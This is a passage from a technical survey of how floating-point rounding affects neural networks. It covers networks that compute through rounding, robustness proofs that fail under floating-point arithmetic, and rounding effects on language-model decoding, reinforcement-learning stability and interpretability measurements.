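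Their theorem assumes a given order of addition, and the weights are chosen for that order. It does not guarantee that the same weights will compute the same function on a machine that adds in another order.

### A language model without activation functions

Foerster's post suggested trying the idea on language models. Eight years later he was a senior member of the team that did so. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model that uses only whole numbers. Every weight is an integer from −127 to 127. The model has no separate activation functions, and the paper says that it relies only on the clipping that happens when a result is too large for the eight-bit format:

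clip(v) = −127 if v < −127, 127 if v > 127, and v otherwise

Sarkar and colleagues compare this to a "hard" version of tanh, a standard activation function that levels off at both ends.

Clipping takes the place of activation functions, but the model has other nonlinearities. It is a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a state forward. Its gates control how much of the old state to keep by multiplying one computed value by another. Before each block, a normalization step divides the values by their average size. Both operations are nonlinear in exact arithmetic, so the model would still be nonlinear without the clipping.

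The blocks that process each position between the recurrent steps are closer to Foerster's network. Each consists of two matrix multiplications in a row, which would be equivalent to a single one if the numbers had unlimited range and precision. At the start of training, typical values in these blocks are around 16, far below the limit of 127, so there is little clipping and the blocks are almost linear apart from rounding to whole numbers. Training has to enlarge some values before clipping can have much effect. The paper's ablations vary the number of perturbed copies and the amount of text in each step, but none removes the clipping to test how much the trained model depends on it.

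With just over a million perturbed copies per update, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and random guessing would give 8. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, with the same number of layers and width reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation in single precision. The comparison is weak evidence about clipping, because the two models have different architectures and the integer model used about 180 times as much processor time.

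This model is easier to describe correctly than Foerster's because its specification defines where every value is clipped. It is also less sensitive to the machine it runs on. Matrix multiplications add their products in a 32-bit integer format large enough to hold the exact total, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. The behaviour would change only if someone ran the weights in a format with different limits.

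### Replaying a network bit for bit

In these networks, as in the tone circuit that Thompson evolved on a chip, the optimizer found a solution that is missing from the design description. The solution fails when the substrate changes, even if the description stays the same. The collapsed version of Murphy's network resembles Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the tone circuit, which kept the wiring but could not tell the tones apart.

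No simulation reproduced the tone circuit's timing, but a rounding network is straightforward to copy exactly because it depends on the rules of arithmetic and not on the particular machine that carries them out. Murphy points out that floating-point error is not random, because each operation rounds by a fixed rule. He checked calculations from his graphics processor against a software library running on an ordinary processor, and they agreed even though the two processors are physically very different. The tone circuit performed worse even on a second chip of the same model.

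To replay the network exactly, an analyst needs the number format, the rounding rule, the treatment of subnormal numbers and the order of the additions. Foerster's network would have behaved differently if TensorFlow had kept subnormal numbers. Murphy had to avoid a common compiler option that rearranges arithmetic to make programs faster. Park and colleagues note that the order of addition on graphics processors often depends on the hardware. If nobody records one of these settings, it becomes an unmeasured variable, but people can write it down or work it out from test calculations. Once they have it, they can repeat the run exactly, with no hidden physical quantity left to measure.

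The failure in these networks therefore comes mainly from misnaming an operation. In Foerster's program, a step called division also sets small values to zero. Once the analyst describes that step as the function f, the network is an ordinary one with a threshold after each layer, and standard methods such as ablation and patching apply. The analyst can also confirm the new description by comparing its output with the machine's on any image.

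This explains how a linear network can do better than a single layer, but not how the network recognizes a 7. Foerster's network has about 670,000 weights and biases. A complete replay of one image would list the values of all 1,034 units and show which ones the machine had flushed to zero. It would not show what any unit responds to, or why a particular combination of units favours one digit. The same problem arises in a network with a conventional activation function. Neither Foerster nor Murphy tried to identify the representations in their trained networks.

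Bit-level access may not be enough to explain even a function of a single number. For one of his constructions, Murphy needed functions that are nonzero only when the input is in a chosen interval. In exact arithmetic, each of these functions is a constant. He knew their purpose and every step of the calculation, and a computer can check them on every possible input. But he had no general method for deriving them, and wrote that he "discovered them with computer search and some elbow grease." A related function, which tests whether a number is negative, is so long that the paper omits 569 lines of it.

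The 500 multiplications in grad1 might look just as opaque in a log, but one sentence can replace them: each multiplication moves the number down one place. A person who knows this rule has an explanation, because they can predict the output for a new input without running the program. Someone with only the log has to run it again, even with complete access to the bits.

Replay is still valuable because it makes explanations easy to test. An analyst could run one layer of Murphy's network in single precision and the others in half precision to find which layers depend on rounding. A proposed rule such as the one for grad1 must match the machine on all 65,536 bit patterns, which a computer can check in moments. Thompson and Layzell had no comparable test for their guess about a stray capacitance.

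## Networks proved safe in exact arithmetic and run in floating point

Formal verification proves that a network behaves in a stated way for every input in some region, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph. There are too many of these versions to test individually, whereas a computer can test a half-precision rounding rule on every possible number.

A proof about a network's behavior is in one respect the strictest form of explanation, since a single wrong prediction refutes it. But it may explain little about the mechanism. For example, a proof that no small change to the input will turn a network's 7 into a 1 need not describe how the network recognizes a 7. Most such proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its results.

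### Carrying bounds through a network

The property people most often try to prove is *robustness*. Image classifiers can fail on adversarial examples, images with changes too slight for a person to notice. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. It is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

*Interval analysis* tries to prove this by computing lower and upper bounds on the network's values, layer by layer. For example, a network might have inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, each of which may change by up to 0.1. Its two neurons compute a + b and a − b and replace negative results with zero. The output is the margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the only other class.

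| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First neuron, a + b | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second neuron, a − b | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Margin, sum of the neurons − 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The lower bound on the margin a − b is the smallest a minus the largest b. The margin stays above zero, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

These bounds are correct but loose. Both neurons stay positive, so the margin is 2a − 0.5, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Interval analysis combines the neurons' worst values as if they were independent, but both neurons depend on the same inputs. If the network subtracted 0.7 instead of 0.5, the lower bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, even though the network would still be robust. A *complete* verifier settles such cases by finding either a proof or a counterexample, but it usually takes much longer.

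Hwang and colleagues proved that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a floating-point network that gives identical answers and that interval analysis can prove robust. The looseness of interval analysis therefore does not limit what a provably robust network can compute. But training has not come close to finding such networks. Hwang and colleagues report that the best provably robust networks are less than 63 per cent accurate on the photographs of CIFAR-10, while ordinary ones exceed 99 per cent.

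### Which network the bound describes

A verifier is also a program, and its own arithmetic rounds. Careful verifiers therefore round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the final interval always contains the exact real-number result. It may not contain the deployed network's result. Consider

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), the numbers that single precision can represent are 2 apart, so the machine rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and the answer is 0. Double precision has 52 stored fraction bits, so it represents 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and gives 1. A verifier working in double precision therefore computes lower and upper bounds of 1, which are correct for the equation but not for a network deployed in single precision.

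Running the verifier in single precision may not help. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, nothing needs rounding and the interval is again from 1 to 1. If it adds 1 first, as the deployed network does, it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 both down and up, which gives an interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains the deployed answer.

Proving a bound for a network's equations is therefore different from proving it for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call these guarantees theoretical and practical soundness. They prove that interval bounds computed by adding numbers in one order may not contain the result of adding them in another. Checking every order separately is impractical, since even ten numbers can be added one after another in about 1.8 million ways.

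### Certificates that failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for robustness proofs that fail on real machines, using the complete verifier MIPVerify on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then made tiny random changes to the nearby image closest to being misclassified until the deployed network gave a different answer.

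"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" reports attacks on 32 images from each of two collections, using five implementations of the same calculation. The attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of these successes but only a fifth of the cases. The paper recommends that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. It also argues that proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than necessary gives no guarantee, because nobody has established how large the error can be.

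Szász and colleagues produced a much larger failure in one of their MNIST networks, which they had deliberately built to react to the environment in which it ran. It was 98.11 per cent accurate at one floating-point precision and 0.11 per cent at another. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed the dependence on precision. A transfer test would have exposed it, but only if the analyst had thought to try the other precision.

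They also found that if people know the deployed network's precision and order of operations, a verifier that follows both gives valid bounds again, such as the interval from 0 to 2 above. When the order is undocumented, it may be possible to recover it. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural-network calculations across different machines, mentions a tool called FPRev that works out the order from measurements.

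If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, an analyst can use an error limit that holds for every order. For a sum of n numbers without overflow,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ the limit is about 4, so it covers both 0 and 1. It is very wide for a sum whose exact value is 1, because the large numbers that cancel still count in full.

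### A certifier that allows for rounding

A limit of this kind is the basis of a method by Toby Murray, which extends a different approach to robustness. A *Lipschitz constant* L is an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at x is m, the network is robust there when

m > L ε

In the two-neuron example, L is 2 and the margin at the centre is 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.25 can alter the answer. For larger networks, analysts calculate L from each layer's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. They calculate the norms once per network, and checking each image then takes milliseconds.

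Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a robustness certifier and proved its code correct with a program verifier. They had found two bugs and a rounding fault in an earlier, unverified certifier. By exploiting one bug, they got it to report that an MNIST network was both correct and robust on 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images, yet they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had declared robust. Their own certifier calculates with exact fractions, but they acknowledge that its specification treats the network as computing with real numbers rather than in floating point.

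In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found, for each of three networks, 30 images that the certifier declared robust even though the deployed network classified another image within the certified radius differently. L usually overstates the network's sensitivity, but this margin was not always large enough to cover the rounding errors.

The radii in these counterexamples were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then searched around ordinary test images at the standard radii, allowing only the pixel values of normal 8-bit images, and found no counterexamples.

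Murray next altered the networks so that large numbers entered the calculation and later cancelled. This changed almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the rounding errors became about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 before. The exact certifier certified 9,549 test images, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. He refuted 204 certificates for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9 per cent of that network's certificates. The search can miss counterexamples, so the number of false certificates may be higher.

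No larger value of L would solve the problem. Rounding makes the output jump, as in the staircase produced by adding and subtracting 256 in bfloat16, and two inputs on either side of a jump can be extremely close together. Murray therefore keeps L for the equations and calculates separate limits on the rounding error. The proof goes from x to any nearby x′ as follows:

1. The certifier observes the deployed margin at x.
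2. The exact margin at x may be smaller by up to E₁.
3. The exact margin at x′ may be smaller again by up to Lε.
4. The deployed margin at x′ may be below the exact one by up to E₂, a limit that covers every input within ε of x.

The network is thus robust at x if

deployed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

To calculate E₁ and E₂, the certifier carries a limit D on the accumulated rounding error through the layers. D is zero at the input, and each layer updates it:

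D ← αD + β

Here α accounts for how much the layer can amplify errors it receives, and is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers the layer's own rounding and grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks at every layer that no result can overflow. The limits hold for any order of addition within a layer.

The certifier's own arithmetic needs the same care. Tobler and colleagues took 19 hours to calculate exact-fraction bounds for CIFAR-10, mostly because of the spectral norms. Their method multiplies a matrix by its transpose, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this with the result. After 12 rounds, the norm is the 4,096th power of the original. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is an upper bound on this norm, and the 4,096th root of that bound is an upper bound on the original norm. For a matrix with 512 rows,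 the bound could be 23 times too large without the repeated multiplication, but after 12 rounds it is less than 0.1 per cent too large.

Murray runs these multiplications in double precision, calculates a limit on their rounding errors and adds it to the bound, so the result is never too low. Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 took 19.5 seconds on a laptop, and the results agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

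### What the allowance costs

The extra terms make the test harder to pass, so the certifier rejects some images that the exact-arithmetic test would accept. Murray measured the percentage of test inputs that each network could have certified in single precision.

| Data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case rounding limits | Limits tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
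| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and measures how much the single-precision values differ from the double-precision ones. This measurement replaces part of the worst-case calculation and can happen before deployment.

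CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because rounding takes up a much larger share of its margin. The rounding limits grow with the size of the input, while Lε grows with the certified radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input, measured as a vector, is 207 times as long as that radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses little more than one point.

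Murray's certifier rejected every counterexample from the earlier searches. On the altered networks, it certified no images at the standard radii, which is safe but left it unable to identify any that were still robust.

An existing verifier, ERAN, also allows for rounding. Murray compared it with his own certifier on the five image networks, measuring the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. On CIFAR-10, allowing for single-precision rounding reduced ERAN's figure from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent and Murray's from 35.95 to 27.52. ERAN did slightly better on MNIST. ERAN certifies a smaller set of changes, so each tool's loss is more informative than the comparison between them. Murray also deliberately set ERAN's rounding allowance low. His certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, and ERAN took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor.

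A proof assistant checked Murray's theory but not the certifier, which is an ordinary Python program. The theory assumes standard rounding with subnormal numbers. TensorFlow still flushes those numbers to zero, as it did in Foerster's linear network, so Murray avoided it. He worked out larger error limits that allow for flushing, but the proof assistant has not checked them. The theory does not cover specialized routines that combine several operations.

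### Verifying the program, or making it exact

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of its equations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases and an incorrect one in 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

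The gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic disappears if the deployed network never rounds. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a plain-language specification, without training. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴. If a layer uses only whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, every partial sum is exact, whatever order the terms are added in. The same reasoning works for fractions that are multiples of a common power of two.

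Using the whole-number condition, or an error limit where it did not apply, Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks. One checks whether 16-digit card numbers are valid and is correct for all 10¹⁶ possible strings. Another finds shortest paths and is exact up to a distance of 4,096. In half precision, it fails on the first step if that step has length 5, because the format cannot represent 4,091. They list the settings that invalidate their certificates, including bfloat16 and Winograd convolution. Weights from ordinary training rarely meet the whole-number condition, so the method suits networks designed for it.

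Hardware might also be designed to match the arithmetic assumed in the proof. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes work towards chips that compute with real numbers to whatever precision is needed, so that a proof about the equations would apply directly to the chip's computation.

### Gaps that nobody designed

Small gaps between exact and floating-point results can arise without anyone designing them. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic its output never falls as x rises, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. Whether such a dip matters depends on the rest of the network.

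Large gaps between a network's behaviour in exact arithmetic and in floating point have so far taken deliberate effort to produce. Jia and Rinard used ordinary trained networks but had to adjust their images to the edge of what the verifier would accept. Murray found no failures around ordinary images at the standard radii until he altered the weights, and Szász and colleagues built their network to produce such a gap. The linear networks trained to compute by rounding also needed special scaling or a table of slopes. So an accidental gap as large as 98.11 against 0.11 per cent seems unlikely for an ordinary image classifier in single precision, but finding no failures in a search does not rule out smaller ones.

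There is less reason for confidence with coarser formats, which are common in language models. When Murray ran the same three networks in half precision, he found counterexamples at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than in single precision. In single precision, an analyst can use his rounding limits to flag a network like the altered ones, whether or not anyone tampered with it. In half precision, however, the limits are so large that his certifier could not certify any images, even for the unaltered networks.

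## Rounding in large language models and in measurements of them

Foerster's and Murphy's small networks computed by rounding, but large language models may not, even though they commonly run in bfloat16. A transfer test, which runs the model at higher precision or with the additions in a different order, can help show whether a particular ability relies on rounding. If it does, the ability should shrink, as it did when the accuracy of Murphy's digit classifier fell from 97 to 39 per cent. If the ability doesn't depend on rounding, it should survive, though the model's wording may change. If rounding harms the ability, higher precision should improve the results.

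The evidence suggests that changes in rounding have little effect on general mathematical ability. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on two sets of competition problems. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, it scored 62.4 per cent on the first set in bfloat16, 63.1 in half precision and 62.4 in single precision. On the second set it scored 29.9, 30.9 and 28.4. Half precision scored highest on both sets, but lowest on the second when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens. None of these differences resembles the fall in accuracy of Murphy's classifier. A narrow skill could still depend on rounding without noticeably changing the average scores.

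### Near ties between tokens

A model's exact wording is much less stable than its scores. In greedy decoding, the program outputs the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared bfloat16 with half precision on identical hardware, using six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights. The two formats produced different text for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

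Suppose the two leading tokens have exact scores of 20.05 and 20.01. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so both scores become 20 and the program has to break the tie by an arbitrary rule. Half precision has steps of about 0.016 in this range and keeps the two scores apart. More generally, if token a leads token b, and a change of format adds errors ε to their scores z, then b overtakes a when

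ε_b − ε_a > z_a − z_b

One such change can alter the rest of the text, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

Du and colleagues checked this explanation on 100 mathematics problems with the smallest model, TinyLlama. On the 59 problems where the texts diverged, the median gap between the top two scores at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 the two scores were exactly tied in bfloat16. On the other problems, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9. Rounding errors had built up through the layers in both groups, and their size did not distinguish the two groups.

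An intervention supported the same account. Whenever the gap fell below 0.001, the program recalculated the final scores in single precision. It did this at about 1 per cent of steps, which raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics processor. Recalculating only the top two scores worked as well as recalculating all of them. Recalculation stopped helping when the program processed eight or more prompts together, because most of the error then came from earlier layers.

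Changing the format mostly did not affect whether the code worked. With Qwen2.5-3B, the two formats produced identical text for only 26.2 per cent of programming problems, but the test result was the same for 97.6 per cent. Mathematics was affected more, with the change of format altering whether this model's final answer was right for 19 per cent of problems. An explanation of how a model solves such problems in general may be able to ignore the format, but an explanation of why it gave a particular answer may have to include it.

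Other details of the program can also change which of two nearly tied tokens a model produces. Wu and Xu compared two versions of attention, one of which rounds an intermediate table that the other keeps at higher precision. In single precision, the two versions agreed to within 0.0001 on every score. In bfloat16, they produced different first tokens for 8 per cent of 500 prompts. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the first token for 1 per cent.

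### Updates lost to rounding

A rounding error can do more damage when a model stores the rounded result and computes the next step from it. Hybrid models do this because they combine attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running state of fixed size and update it after every token.

If a value of 1 stored in bfloat16 should shrink by 0.1 per cent per token, rounding can keep it at 1 indefinitely. After one token it should be 0.999, but the nearest bfloat16 numbers are 1 and about 0.996, so it rounds back to 1. The same thing happens at every later token. Without rounding, the value would fall to about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens.

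Weng, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Lost in Rounding*, measured how such errors affected six hybrid reasoning models on 590 mathematics problems. They changed only the format of the stored recurrent state and kept the weights and other internal values in bfloat16. They also tried *stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. In the example above, 0.999 would become 0.996 about a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the value would shrink at the right rate on average.

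| Model | Change in answer length with bfloat16 state | Accuracy, single-precision state | Accuracy, bfloat16 state | Accuracy, bfloat16 state with stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | +20% | 89.3% | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | +19% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | +8% | 92.5% | 87.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +27% | 85.6% | 70.8% | 87.6% |
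| Qwen3-Next-80B | +7% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | +1% | 92.9% | 93.4% | – |

Five of the six models reasoned at greater length with a bfloat16 state than with a single-precision one, and two lost significant accuracy. Nearly all the lost answers came from runs that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. When Weng and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 for the unfinished problems, the accuracy gap for Qwen3.5-9B shrank from 14.7 to 6.9 points. Even then, 93 of its runs did not finish with the bfloat16 state, compared with 44 with the single-precision state. Of those 93, 79 were repeating the same passage exactly.

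Rounding harms these models and they do not make use of it, since higher precision either helps or makes no significant difference. Stochastic rounding narrows down the cause because it uses the same coarse format but removes the consistent bias of ordinary rounding. In four of the five affected models, it removed nearly all the extra answer length. In the fifth, Nemotron-3, it restored accuracy but left answers about 5 per cent longer. Weng and colleagues could not explain this, or why Falcon was unaffected.

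They then looked for the parts responsible. Each recurrent layer in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 has many heads, which forget old information at different rates. Applying stochastic rounding to the quarter of the heads with intermediate rates removed essentially all the extra length. Applying it to randomly chosen heads did not, and neither did applying it to the groups of heads that contributed most to the difference in next-token predictions when both versions read the same fixed text. That measurement identified the wrong heads here, although it is a natural way to look for the source of a precision problem. When a model reads a fixed text, its small errors can't change what it writes next.

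### Two programs with the same weights

Rounding can influence a model's weights during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question and receives a reward for each. Training raises the probability of the tokens in better answers and lowers the probability of those in worse answers. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast *inference engine* and calculate the updates with a separate *training engine*. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they give the same token different probabilities because their low-level routines, orders of addition and precision differ.

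Call the training engine's probabilities π and the inference engine's μ. For an answer y with reward R(y), the intended update follows

average of R(y) ∇ log π(y), over answers drawn from π

But the answers come from μ, so the average is biased. In principle, multiplying each term by π(y)/μ(y) corrects this. The ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences can compound. If π exceeds μ by 0.1 per cent on each of 5,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is about 150. A few answers can then dominate the update. Developers often cap the ratio or discard answers with extreme ratios, which brings back some bias.

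Qi and colleagues proposed changing the number format instead. Half precision has steps eight times finer than bfloat16's, so the two engines' results are more often identical. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. Developers had largely abandoned half precision for training because its narrow range can turn small gradients into zero. A standard remedy is to multiply the error by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then divide them by the same factor. Qi and colleagues also argue that range matters less at this stage, because earlier training has settled the typical size of the model's internal values.

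The test of this change used 1,460 mathematics problems that the small DeepSeek model initially solved in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts. A sound training method should teach the model to solve nearly all of them. In bfloat16, a common method with no correction for the mismatch peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, and then deteriorated. The only correction that kept bfloat16 training stable reached 95 per cent. In half precision, a simpler method reached 99 per cent.

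They also kept bfloat16 for training but ran the inference engine in single precision. This made training stable too, although generation was nearly three times slower. So coarse rounding in the training engine was not enough by itself to cause the collapse.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a more direct test by introducing VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same routines as the training engine and adds numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests. In one experiment with a 30-billion-weight model, training with an ordinary inference engine began to fail after step 280. The reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on separate test problems. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached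 0.753 on training problems and 0.534 on test problems. The two runs differed only in the mismatch, so the mismatch was enough to cause the failure.

Finer rounding may not always solve the problem. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that switching to half precision did not prevent collapse in their experiment. They found that the mismatch grew during training but stayed small if they cut the size of each update to a tenth. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where the model amplifies small numerical differences. Long answers may add to the problem. The average length in their runs rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 shortly before the instability, and their upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient grows with the square of the length. These findings are compatible with the VeXact result, because rounding can introduce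 the initial difference while training determines how large it becomes.

### Did training exploit the mismatch?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* states that the optimizer "exploits numerical artifacts in the trainer's forward pass". Its evidence comes from the first ten training steps of a small model. After each update, the experimenters recalculated the probabilities of tokens from earlier answers. These should have risen if the answer had earned a better-than-average reward. With the ordinary inference engine, 17.3 per cent of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, whereas all moved in the right direction with VeXact.

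This shows that some updates improved the training engine's version of the model without improving the version that writes the answers. In Foerster's network, by contrast, rounding supplied a useful operation and accuracy rose. Here the reward depended only on the text from the inference engine, so the model gained nothing from a quirk of the training engine. Even if individual updates followed errors caused by the mismatch between the engines, the mismatch harmed training, and the reward eventually fell.

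The errors were partly systematic. In one common set-up, the training engine recalculates the probabilities of the generated tokens before each update. In the VeXact experiments, this skewed the updates, more strongly for tokens from worse-than-average answers. Qi and colleagues saw another sign of a systematic effect. Before their bfloat16 runs collapsed, one engine began giving some tokens a probability near 1 while the other, with the same weights, gave them a probability near 0. They suspect a bias in the optimization but have not established what it is.

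*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) points out that these methods improve one policy and deploy another. It proposes accepting an update only after checking how far the two engines would disagree following it. In experiments with eight-bit generation, this check improved stability and average reasoning scores.

A model could still learn to exploit the inference engine's rounding, which does affect the reward. Evidence of this would be a skill that earns reward in that engine but disappears when the same weights run at higher precision. The collapses described above are not such evidence, because the reward was falling in the engine that produced the answers.

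### Outliers that rounding did not cause

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic tested whether finite precision explained another oddity of language models. A transformer passes information between its layers through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. Tim Dettmers had found that certain positions in this list held values up to 20 times larger than any others. This was surprising because no individual position should be special. Every layer reads and writes the list through tables of weights that can mix its positions in any way, so in principle one could rotate the whole list, adjust the tables to compensate, and get a model that computes the same function.

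In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) considered three possible causes: the normalization step that rescales the list, finite precision, and the Adam optimizer. Finite precision was a candidate because adding numbers of very different sizes loses information, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small signals in separate positions. To detect special positions, they used kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and should be about 3 if a model's information lies in arbitrary directions.

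They first trained a 200-million-weight model with a normalization step that treats all directions alike. The outliers still appeared, which ruled out normalization as the cause. They then randomly rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted its weights to match. This was a kind of transfer test, since the equations stayed the same but the numbers being rounded changed. Performance barely changed, so the trained model did not depend on how rounding affected particular positions.

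Rounding might still have mattered during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained new models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the residual stream. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations when every layer had the same rotation, but almost vanished there too when each layer had a different one. The researchers considered this strong, though not completely conclusive, evidence against finite precision as the cause of the outliers.

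That left Adam as the main suspected cause. Adam divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its results depend on the choice of coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus later tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-weight model with Adam and with ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. This is good evidence that Adam produced the outliers in that small model, but it does not show which part of Adam's procedure was responsible or rule out other causes in larger models.

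The outliers were a real feature of the weights and activations, but explaining them required knowing the training method as well as the network's architecture. A strange pattern in a model's internal values is therefore weak evidence that the model computes by rounding.

### Round-off in the measurements

Rounding can also create patterns that are not in the model's underlying calculation. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly before answering. It recorded the models' scores for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions after each repetition. Sometimes all the scores changed by exactly the same amount, so the model's preferences between the answers did not change. An analyst might take this plateau as a sign that the model had stopped weighing the options.

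In bfloat16, these plateaus made up 74 of 992 steps in one model and 76 of 992 in another. All of them vanished when Luo and Yu calculated only the final scores in single precision, using the same bfloat16 internal states. Those states must have contained differences between the answers that rounding in the final calculation had hidden. The plateaus also vanished when the repeated layers ran in single precision. With single-precision scores, much of the change in scores was still common to all the answers. In the first model, removing this common part reduced the total size of the changes by 44.3 per cent in bfloat16 and 44.6 per cent with single-precision scores.

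Round-off is especially troublesome when the quantity of interest is a small difference between large numbers. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, encountered this in a study of merged models. To merge two skills, a developer can train separate copies of a model on tasks A and B, then add both sets of weight changes to the original. The two sets may interfere with each other. Zhu measured this by comparing the internal state h of four models:

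interference = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(original)

If the effects of the two changes add up, the interference is zero. Suppose the four values are 1.012, 1.003, 1.008 and 1.000, which give an interference of 0.001. Rounding them to bfloat16 gives about 1.0156, 1.0000, 1.0078 and 1.0000, so the calculated interference is about 0.0078, nearly eight times the true value.

Zhu measured how much new interference each layer generated and concluded that 75 to 90 per cent of the measurement made in bfloat16 was round-off. When Zhu recalculated the layers in single precision from the same starting states, the measurement shrank to between 14 and 23 per cent of its former size, and its direction was almost unrelated to the one measured in bfloat16. Round-off had also made the total over all layers look like a universal constant. Across the twelve conditions tested, the total ranged only from 0.0101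 to 0.0116 in bfloat16, but varied more than threefold in single precision, from 0.0012 to 0.0040.

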